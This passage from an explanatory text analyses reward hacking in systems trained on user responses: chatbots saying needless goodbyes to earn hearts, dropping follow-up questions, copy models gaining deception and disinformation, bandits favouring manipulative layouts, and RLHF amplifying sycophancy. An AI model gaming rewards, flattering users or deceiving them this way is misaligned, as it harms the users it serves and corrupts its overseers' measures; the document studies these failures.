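Composer's tricks depended on how the pipeline handled its data, but Han and colleagues found one at Meta that depended on users' habits. They trained three versions of a chatbot from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight on the hearts their predictor expected a reply to receive. That weight was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The training program repeatedly generated four candidate replies to a prompt and updated the model on the selected one, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

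The team then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

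Out of a million replies, users gave the baseline about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The most visible change in the heart-trained versions was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. To guard against the familiar trick of padding, the team had checked that the reward model had little preference for long replies, and the length of replies hardly changed.

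Saying goodbye was the trick that did appear. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice to chat and wished her a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Farewells earned hearts because people often leave a heart as they sign off. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model estimates only how often replies of a certain kind, in a certain kind of conversation, got hearts, so it can't distinguish a farewell that pleased the user from one that merely came when pleased users give hearts. In the logs, the farewell and the heart both came at the end of a good conversation, but training produced farewells without the good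 conversations.

If each "bye" message earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone and closing remarks that don't contain the word. Follow-up questions fell by half, which suggests that the habit of closing conversations spread well beyond messages containing "bye". It is less clear whether the warmth was also a hack. It may be part of the job for someone who came for company, but it isn't for someone who wanted a fact.

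It is easier to show that helpfulness fell than to say by how much. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these are percentages of a reward model's score, which has an arbitrary zero point. The scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of d between two replies means that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss, and to the moderate version about 52% of the time, which is a small one.

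The significance test also understates the uncertainty. Han and colleagues randomised users, but their test treats the million prompts in each group as independent. One person may send fifty prompts, and people surely differ in how freely they give hearts. For the moderate version the p-value is 0.034, and a variance just 17% larger would lift it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten prompts per user, with a correlation of 0.02 between the same person's responses, would increase the variance by 18% (1 + 9 × 0.02 = 1.18). The aggressive version's gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times what the test assumes.

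To fix this, the team tried several weights and favoured the moderate one. They list the resulting model as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. This seems generous, since its share of "bye" replies had nearly tripled and it had also lost the follow-up questions. One extra farewell in about every eighty replies is hard to see when reading samples.

They suggest a stronger remedy for later work: counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each score had its own set of prompts, so replies scored by the heart predictor got no helpfulness score that could have penalized a needless goodbye. Under the proposed rule, a goodbye could still earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not when she had just said hello.

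### When the predicted gain does not arrive

Nie and colleagues, who train Meta's AI characters, examined several such signals and concluded that models of them were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. One reason was the same ending bias. Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they say thank you and good night at the end of a conversation, and Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Another reason was that users delay their thumbs-up when the character asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that comes later, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to score wordy answers above clarifying questions.

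Because of the delay bias, a chatbot trained on thumbs-up would ask too few questions, since asking one passes up a reward. The reverse happened at Cursor, where Composer asked too many questions because asking avoided a penalty. In both cases, the score doesn't reflect whether the user needed to be asked.

A model that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation should have a different bias from one that predicts thumbs-up. It would score a farewell badly even when the user is ready to leave, because a farewell tends to end the conversation. The signal models also had two more general problems. The ratio of positive to negative responses varies with the use, from romantic role-play to image generation, so a model can predict the response by recognising the topic. The models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. Hacking is probably less of a danger with these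 two problems, because Meta's training holds the earlier turns fixed and changes only the final reply, but they do make the scores a poorer guide to that reply.

Before each release of the characters, the team computes a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In a seven-day A/B test, it raised engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) by 0.05% and lowered engagement depth (how much they used them, among those who used them at all) by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

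Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply for which the reward model had little reliable data, so its high scores there were meaningless. Version 12's reward model was wrong about how users would respond, whereas Meta's heart predictor correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts were a poor guide to helpfulness. An A/B test on the recorded response quickly exposes an error like Version 12's, but the aggressive heart-trained chatbot would have won one.

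The team responded by setting a 65% ceiling on win rates, with 60% as the ideal. They also treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and they keep the signal models out of the direct reward. (*PushGen* (2025) describes similar caution about using clicks to train a model that writes phone notifications.) Engagement recovered over the next three versions, and version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

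That can't be credited to the ceiling alone, because the team also revised its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emojis, which version 12 had used far too often. A ceiling on each step also doesn't limit the total change across versions. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if each of five successive versions beats the last one 60% of the time, the fifth will beat the starting version about 88% of the time according to the same reward model. Meta retrains its reward models on fresh data between versions, which should help. The gap between the win rates looks like a more informative warning sign than a high win rate, since a model that had really improved could also win 70% of the time, but it would be odd for it to lose on the internal conversations.

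The emojis were hard to remove through the reward alone. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward them directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean up the conversations used as prompts as well. Another possible explanation is that the reward model still gave higher scores to the bubbly wording that emojis tend to accompany.

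### Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate

Some apparent improvements may well be real. Jackson and colleagues report that reinforcement learning produced a Tab model that makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers accepted 300 and rejected 700 (an invented rate). The new model makes 790 suggestions, of which they accept about 303 and reject 487. Under the simplified reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, the total more than doubles, from 50 to about 106, and nearly all of the gain comes from the 213 fewer rejections. This is a real benefit if rejected suggestions break a programmer's concentration, as Jackson and colleagues believe, but it isn't evidence that Tab now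 writes more of the code.

Withholding suggestions can't fully explain the higher acceptance rate. If that were all the new model had learned, then at best it would have dropped 210 of every 1,000 suggestions, all of which programmers were going to reject anyway. The acceptance rate would then have risen by a factor of 1/0.79, or about 27%. The reported rise is slightly larger, and no real filter is perfect, so some of the suggestions the model still makes must have become easier to accept. They may have become more accurate, but they may also have become safer and more obvious, such as a closing bracket where the old model would have suggested a whole function. Cursor's actual reward takes account of a suggestion's size, which should discourage the shift to safer suggestions, but the two published percentages aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

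GitHub's releases of next edit suggestions show how much the same ratio can conceal. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

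GitHub's April release was the weakest of the three by acceptance rate and its November release the strongest, but the order reverses when they are ranked by the number of accepted suggestions. Some developers told GitHub that the feature was too eager, while others wanted it to jump in immediately and continuously, so user feedback doesn't settle which measure is better.

One response is to measure something closer to the work, such as how much suggested code programmers keep. For its ordinary code completions, GitHub reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that programmers accept and keep. A model that had only switched to short, safe suggestions would have had trouble raising the second number. Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, from a rival vendor, calls acceptance rate too easy to game and proposes characters per opportunity instead. Under that measure, withholding suggestions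 no longer helps, because missed opportunities still count. The paper expresses hope for a metric that nobody can game, but counting characters can reward padding, as GitHub found when an early version of its model filled completions with comments.

In Cursor's A/B test, a larger share of Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code, but if the company counts this per edit, a model could raise the figure by avoiding risky edits. For example, a model might receive 60 easy requests, where 54 edits last, and 40 risky ones, where 16 do, for a rate of 70%. If it answers half of the risky requests with a question instead, 62 of 80 edits last. The rate rises to 77.5%, but users get eight fewer lasting edits. Dissatisfied follow-up messages also fell in Cursor's test, which is some evidence that Composer's gain didn't come from avoiding risky edits, though responses arrived 10.3% faster, which may have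 pleased users by itself. Counting lasting edits per request would reveal the loss, provided that the count allows for questions that lead to a good edit later.

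## Learning which layout, wording or notification gets a response

Cursor's models produce code, which a programmer can judge. Other learning systems choose parts of the interface, such as the text on a button, the order of a menu or the wording of a phone notification. These systems score higher by finding designs that people respond to, but people respond for many reasons besides being well served.

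### A bandit on a sign-up page

Companies often make these choices with a bandit algorithm, which picks repeatedly from the same set of options and gradually favours the ones that have worked best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler with a row of them has to find the best machine without wasting too many tokens on the others. Unlike an ordinary A/B test, which keeps the same split of users until the end, a bandit shifts users to the leading version while it is still learning.

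Suppose a page selling a subscription has two possible button texts and two possible layouts. In one layout the button stays in place, and in the other it loads late and appears where the visitor is about to tap. The rates below are invented.

| Version | Click because they want the service | Click by accident or under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See plans", fixed button | 6% | 0% | 6% |
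| "See plans", late button | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| "Only 2 places left", fixed button | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| "Only 2 places left", late button | 5% | 6% | 11% |

Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, handles each visitor in four steps:

1. For every version, the program turns its past clicks and non-clicks into a range of plausible click rates. The range is wide at first and narrows as data come in.
2. It draws one rate at random from each range.
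3. It shows the visitor the version with the highest draw.
4. It records whether she clicks and updates that version's range.

Because the draws are random, the program still sometimes shows a version it has little data on. If the honest page and the last version have each had 100 visitors, with 6 and 11 clicks respectively, the honest page still gets the higher draw about one time in nine. After 1,000 visitors each, with 60 and 110 clicks, this happens less than once in a thousand draws. The program then shows almost everyone the last version. Out of 10,000 visitors, 1,100 click, but only 500 of them want the service, compared with 600 on the honest page.

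The algorithm has worked as intended, because its only data are the totals in the right-hand column. Rewarding it for purchases instead of clicks would remove most of the accidents, since people who tapped by mistake back out, but it would still count buyers rushed by a false shortage. Rewarding it for subscriptions that customers keep for three months would be better still, but each result would take three months to arrive.

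Even the click count can be inaccurate. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft in which extra code made pages slightly slower to respond to a click, yet recorded clicks went up. A bandit rewarded for recorded clicks would have chosen the slower page, because the delay gave browsers more time to report each click before leaving the page, so fewer clicks were lost.

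*An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon's engineers used Thompson sampling to choose the layout of a message promoting one of the company's services. The message consisted of a title, an image, a list of bullet points, a button to accept and a link to decline. The image had three alternatives and the other parts had two each, which makes 48 possible layouts. The model gave a weight to every alternative and every pair of alternatives, so a customer's response to one layout also updated its estimates for other layouts that shared some of the same alternatives.

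The experiment ran for 12 days, with tens of thousands of showings a day for each of three competing algorithms. The winning layout did 21% better than the median layout and 44% better than the worst. Hill and colleagues estimate that a conventional test of all 48 layouts would have needed 66 days to detect a 5% difference. Layout plainly mattered, though the true gain is probably a little smaller than measured, because the best of 48 measured rates is usually partly due to luck.

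The alternatives may all have been honest, but the link to decline was one of the five parts, so the algorithm was also choosing how customers could decline, based on how many accepted. Hill and colleagues add that easy, automatic filtering may encourage designers to try riskier ideas. That is sensible if the filter removes bad ideas, but a filter based only on sales will let some of them through.

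### Reminders that get a lesson done

Duolingo, the language-learning app, uses a bandit algorithm to choose the wording of its daily practice reminders. Yancey and Settles described it in a 2020 paper, *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. The engineers started from about 200 million reminders sent over five weeks. Duolingo has published the data, which record the template used for each reminder and whether the user "converted" within two hours. The algorithm's reward is a completed lesson, according to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*.

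An ordinary bandit would have overrated some templates. Messages about a streak (an unbroken run of daily practice), for example, are "asleep" for most people because they make sense only for someone who has one. People with long streaks tend to practise whatever message they get, so streak messages would look more effective than they are. The engineers therefore compared each template only with others sent to the same type of learner.

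Templates are also more persuasive when they are new, and an ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best one and repeat it until users stopped noticing it. Duolingo's version lowers the score of a template that the user has seen recently, then lets the score "recover" along the forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary. The engineers therefore had to model one way the system's outputs change its users. Yancey and Settles report 0.5% more daily active users and a 2% rise in new-user retention over a strong baseline.

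A completed lesson is a much better reward signal than a tap on the notification, because the reminder is meant to get people to practise. But the reward is the same whether a learner is eager to practise or rushes through an easy lesson to stop the reminders. The company concedes that most people have probably swiped a reminder away and felt a bit guilty. Deconstructor of Fun, an industry analysis site, collects examples of the wording, including "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." People write these templates, so the pressure in them is deliberate. The bandit adjusts how many users get guilt-inducing messages and how many get friendlier ones, based on which messages lead to completed lessons.

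Pressure doesn't always work best. Neowin's *Duolingo is now mixing A/B testing and copy testing* describes another Duolingo wording test, in which 8% more German users agreed to notifications when the request explained how reminders help people reach their learning goals. The same approach made no difference in Spanish.

The time horizon also matters for notifications, because a user who gets too many may switch them off, and an algorithm that counts only the next two hours loses no reward when she does. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to send a notification, and a production experiment showed better retention. An algorithm that counts later visits is rewarded for sending fewer notifications if frequent ones drive people away, but for sending more if they bring people back.

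### Worse search results, better numbers

An experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows how a worse design can score better, although it involved no learning algorithm. A bug in the experiment showed some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results beside them. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug counted as a success by those standards. A bandit algorithm rewarded for either one would have learned to show everyone the poor results.

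To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Sessions per user became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back. A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. The number of queries per session is ambiguous. The experimenters would like it to fall, provided that people complete their tasks, but a user who makes fewer queries may have given up. Revenue may still count, but not at the expense of sessions per user.

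Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. Bad results push her to 2.2 queries per session, which raises the total by 10% to 22. If she then grows tired of Bing and drops to 9 sessions, the total falls to 19.8, and the company is worse off than before. The old measure shows the gain within days, but the loss may come after the test has ended.

Sessions per user is harder to raise by frustrating people, though not impossible. Someone who fails to find an answer in the morning and tries again after lunch has had two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would prefer to count completed tasks if they had a good way to identify them. The measure suits search, where people come with a purpose and leave when they have achieved it. For a video feed or a companion chatbot, more sessions could equally indicate compulsion.

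### Dark patterns that nobody asked for

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers have found them on more than 1,200 shopping websites and in over 95% of the popular Android apps they examined. Companies may be deceiving people on purpose, or A/B testing may be producing dark patterns even when nobody wants them.

The second argument begins with a designer who knows that people tend to copy each other, but not whether "7 people are looking at this hotel" will sell more rooms than some other phrase. She tests both. The test measures something that matters to the company and changes quickly, usually clicks or sales. A misleading design can raise that number at once, while the damage to users' trust builds up slowly and often goes unmeasured. The team keeps whichever version scores higher. After a few hundred such tests,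 the product may be full of small deceptions, even though each decision seemed to follow the data.

Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. When designers predict so poorly, the measure largely determines which changes survive. The Bing bug shows that a harmful change can score well on the measure even if nobody designed it. In early 2020 Google changed the labels on its search ads, which made the ads hard to tell from ordinary results and presumably brought more clicks. It reversed the change after a public backlash.

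Other deceptive designs could not have arisen from testing by accident. TurboTax, a tax-filing service, hid the free version that it had to offer low-income Americans. About 140 shopping sites displayed countdown timers, which someone had to program, for offers that stayed open after the timer reached zero. Outside vendors sell such features ready-made.

A/B testing therefore explains why dark patterns survive better than it explains how they originate. Someone has to build a fake timer before a team can test it, but the team can then learn from tests whether the timer increases sales and how many minutes it should show. The Bing case is evidence that testing doesn't have to lead to dark patterns, because the experimenters noticed the absurd result and changed the measure. But those search results were obviously terrible, and a team is less likely to be alarmed by a slightly smaller "Sponsored"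 label.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

A bandit chooses a design for one visit, which suits a sales page but works much less well for a menu that someone uses every day. Moving a menu item to a better place can slow down a person who has memorised the old one. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats adaptation as planning several changes ahead.

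In their system, the state consists of the current menu and estimates of the user's expertise (how well she knows where each item is) and interest (how often she uses it). The actions are to move or swap items or whole groups, add or remove a separator, or leave the menu unchanged. The reward is the predicted fall in her average selection time, weighted by her interest in each item. The prediction comes from models of how people search menus, by reading from the top, skipping to the right group or remembering the item's position. The planner simulates many sequences of changes, makes the first change in the most promising one, and plans again after the user's next session.

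Eighteen people tried it on 15-item menus, making 6,480 selections across three kinds of menu. A selection took 2,162 milliseconds on average with the planned menus, 2,283 with menus that never changed and 2,298 with menus sorted by frequency of use. The planned menus therefore cut selection time by a modest 5% or so compared with menus that never changed. Sorting by frequency, the obvious greedy method, saved no time, and participants found its reshuffling confusing.

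Todi and colleagues write that their system can change the interface but "cannot change the human", who learns and develops new interests by processes of her own. Their own equations contradict this for expertise. A user's familiarity with an item in a given position is

B = Σ (T − t_j)^(−1/2)

where T is the present time and the t_j are the times at which she selected it there. The time to read the item is proportional to 1/(1 + B). If she selected it 1, 4 and 9 time units ago, B is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83, and she reads it in about 35% of the time that an unfamiliar item takes. The planner updates B after every simulated session, so it can leave an item in place in order to let her get faster. It plans for a change in the human, and one she would welcome.

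When a user's interests change, her average selection time can fall even though the menu hasn't improved. In a menu with two commands, suppose the top one takes 1 second to select and the bottom one takes 3. A user who needs both equally often averages 2 seconds. If the convenience of the top command leads her to use it 80% of the time, her average falls to 1.4 seconds, but she may have given up a command that suited her work better. If a planner is rewarded for shorter selection times and can predict this shift, causing it would increase the planner's reward.

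Todi and colleagues' planner has no such reason, because its simulated clicks always follow the interests she has now. That assumption is doubtful as a description of people, but it keeps the planner from gaining anything by changing her interests, just as J_fixed gives no credit for changing a user's tastes. Drift can still happen as a side effect, because after each real session the system re-estimates her interests from her latest clicks, which include any habits the last menu encouraged. The experiment couldn't have revealed such drift, since participants were told which item to select.

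In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) start from the opposite premise, that an adaptive interface will change how people behave, so models built from people using fixed interfaces may predict badly. They train a simulated user, which learns to operate the interface, together with an interface agent, which learns to rearrange it. In the main task, the simulated user dresses a game character to match a target, using a toolbar with three slots, and the interface agent decides which items fill the slots. Both get the same reward, which rises as the character approaches the target and falls with the time taken. The interface agent isn't given the target and can't influence it, because the program draws the target at random before the task begins, so the agent can earn reward only by helping the simulated user match it.

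Twelve people then used the trained interface in virtual reality. They needed 32% fewer actions per task than with a fixed toolbar (4.23 against 6.19), but took about as long (12.8 seconds against 12.6). Counting only actions would therefore have made the interface look more helpful than it was. Langerak and colleagues suggest that the time didn't fall because people had learned the order of the fixed toolbar, and their simulated user doesn't model that learning.

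Both systems reward a predicted saving of effort. A group in Valencia has aimed at engagement instead, which is riskier. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, planned to calculate it in training from event counts, the total number of user actions and the time to complete a task. A confusing page can increase the number of actions just as poor results increased Bing's queries. Their later *Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces* (2024) mixes two sources of reward:

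R = (1 − σ)G + σI

G reflects what users in general respond to, I reflects the individual's own preferences, and σ sets the balance.

Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, used feedback from 33 master's students to personalise an interface. Each student ranked 64 four-second clips of the interface changing its layout, font size, colours or density by repeatedly choosing between two clips. The team then trained a separate agent for each student, using a general model of engagement adjusted by that student's rankings. The students rated their satisfaction with the adaptive interface at 6.90 out of 10, compared with 5.93 for a fixed one, and their engagement at 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.18.

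The study had no group with adaptation but without personal feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed. It probably did contribute, because in an earlier experiment the same researchers used one feedback model for everybody and found no significant difference from a fixed interface. The students may also have favoured designs because they had helped to choose them. The timing matters for reward hacking because Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues collected the preferences before the agent did anything, so the agent could not influence them. The drawback is that a four-second clip shows an interface's appearance much better than how it works.

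### Designs and copy that a model writes

All these systems choose among options that people supplied. A language model can also write the options, and it may produce a dark pattern without having learned that dark patterns get more responses.

*Create a Fear of Missing Out*, a 2025 study by Krauß, McGill and colleagues, examined web designs produced with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Twenty participants used ChatGPT to build part of a web shop, then asked in neutral words for changes that would serve a business goal, such as increasing sales. All twenty sites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Only four participants voiced concern. *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Shen and colleagues, examined 312 shop components generated by four families of models. More than a third contained a dark pattern, and dark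 patterns were more common in components tied to the company's interests.

No shopper had clicked on any of these designs, so the models can't have learned them from shoppers' responses to them. The models most likely copied the designs from their training data, which include the code of real shops and plenty of marketing advice. The copies may still reflect other companies' optimisation, if the original shops kept their countdown timers because the timers won A/B tests.

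Copied patterns and patterns a model learns because they are rewarded call for different remedies. A developer can look for copied patterns before launch, and they won't become more common merely because people use the site. Rewarded patterns can become more common with every round of training, and may take forms that no checklist includes. The way to tell the two apart is to compare a model trained on users' responses with its earlier version, or with a closely related model that didn't have that training.

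*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a test Meta ran on live advertising. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text in several variations. The older model behind the tool was trained to imitate selected ads. For the new model, AdLlama, Meta trained a reward model on the past performance of ads, then used reinforcement learning to produce text that should draw more clicks. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, AdLlama's click-through rate was 6.7% higher than the older model's (p = 0.03).

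Since the older model also imitated ads, the gain is a fair estimate of what training on clicks added. Both a clearer description of the product and an exaggerated one would raise the click-through rate, so the rate doesn't show which kind of text earned the clicks. Advertisers see the variations before running them, which should stop plain falsehoods about their own goods, but they are also paying for clicks and may accept exaggeration.

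El and Zou measured the honesty of the text directly in *Moloch's Bargain*, also from 2025. They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience simulated by another language model. The audience chose between competing texts, and the researchers trained the writing models on the ones that won. They then checked texts from before and after training for deception and other harms.

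| Setting | Gain with the audience | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3% sales | +14.0% deceptive marketing |
| Elections | +4.9% vote share | +22.3% disinformation, +12.5% populist rhetoric |
| Social media | +7.5% engagement | +188.6% disinformation, +16.3% promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The comparison is with the same models before training, so copying can't explain the increase. The training rewarded whatever won, and a pitch that invents an attractive detail can beat an accurate one when the audience can't check it.

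The percentages are relative, so the near-tripling of disinformation on social media may have started from a low level. El and Zou's simulated audience also can't return a faulty product or remember who misled it, and real customers may be harder or easier to fool. Meta's experiment had a real audience but reported clicks, not whether the ads were honest. Checking a sample of ad texts from both of Meta's models against the products they describe would help fill that gap.

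## Flattery and agreement that users reward

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Users often tell a chatbot what they think before it answers, so the easiest way to please them is to agree. If a novelist says that her first chapter is ready for publishers and asks for an opinion, "yes" may well earn a thumbs-up even when the chapter is weak. One such rating does little harm, but a reward model trained on millions of ratings can learn to favor agreement. A chatbot trained to score well on that model may then agree much more often than users' slight preference for agreement would suggest.

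### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on a reward model built from people's judgments. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let A(x, y) be 1 if answer y endorses the user's position in prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The sycophancy of a policy π is how often it endorses such positions on average:

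S(π) = E_{x∼D_false} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ A(x, y) ] ]

where D_false is the set of prompts with a false position. Errors that a model would make without any hint from the user don't count.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the rate of agreement on a prompt by

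N · Cov( A(x, y), U(y)^(N−1) )

where U(y) is the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher than y. When N is large, the power N − 1 shrinks the contribution of everything except the very best-scoring answers. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers are over-represented at the top of the ranking, even if most of them are further down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user believes something false, and a chatbot agrees with her in 20% of its answers and corrects her in the other 80%. Scores for corrections are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and scores for agreeing answers from 1 to 11. The scores favor agreement only slightly, since a random agreeing answer beats a random correction about 60% of the time. But only agreeing answers can score above 10, and a tenth of them do, which makes 2% of all answers. Suppose the system selects the highest-scoring of 16 answers.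 The chance that at least one scores above 10 is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, and in that case an agreeing answer wins. Otherwise, the winner agrees with her about 20% of the time. Overall, the selected answer agrees with her about 42% of the time, more than double the original rate.

| Answers to choose from | Agreement rate if agreeing answers score a point higher | Agreement rate if corrections score a point higher |
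|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 26% | 14% |
| 16 | 42% | 5% |
| 64 | 78% | 0.1% |

Training the chatbot has a similar effect. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward, and rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. If agreeing earns one point more than not agreeing, the odds of agreement are multiplied by e^β. Agreement that starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2.

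The right-hand column of the table shows that optimisation amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model has learned to score higher, whether that is agreement or correction. The effect also depends on the chatbot's existing behaviour, so one that can give the right answer and almost never agrees with a mistaken user has little agreement to amplify.

The lead comes from raters who compare agreeing answers with corrections. In the Bradley–Terry reward models described earlier, it depends on the average log-odds of a win for agreement, which can't be predicted from the overall win rate alone. Strong disapproval of a few terrible answers can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement. For example, raters might compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction, preferring nine of them 60% of the time and the tenth, an outrageous one, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins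 54% of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. Across all the prompts, a chatbot was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, which suggests that the prompts where agreement scores higher can outweigh the others.

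### Who is doing the rating

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with her because it looks correct, while a stranger is less likely to share her mistake. The conjecture matters a great deal for systems that learn from ratings in their own interface, because the person who presses the thumbs-up button is nearly always the person who asked.

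*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. An AI grader rated how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
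|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was two equally agreeable answers. In the remaining cases, much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is what a good assistant should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

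The exception is the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people judged answers to their own questions. It fits the conjecture about such raters, although the datasets also differ in their instructions, users and the models that wrote the answers. A small overall gap is also less reassuring than it looks, because the best-of-N example began with a slight preference too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these judgments, so their results don't show how far training would enlarge the gap.

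They did run a training experiment in which an AI judge supplied the reward. They had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%).

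The gap grew steadily, consistent with the theory. But the team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a badly worded rubric can cause the problem, but it doesn't show that most rubrics do.

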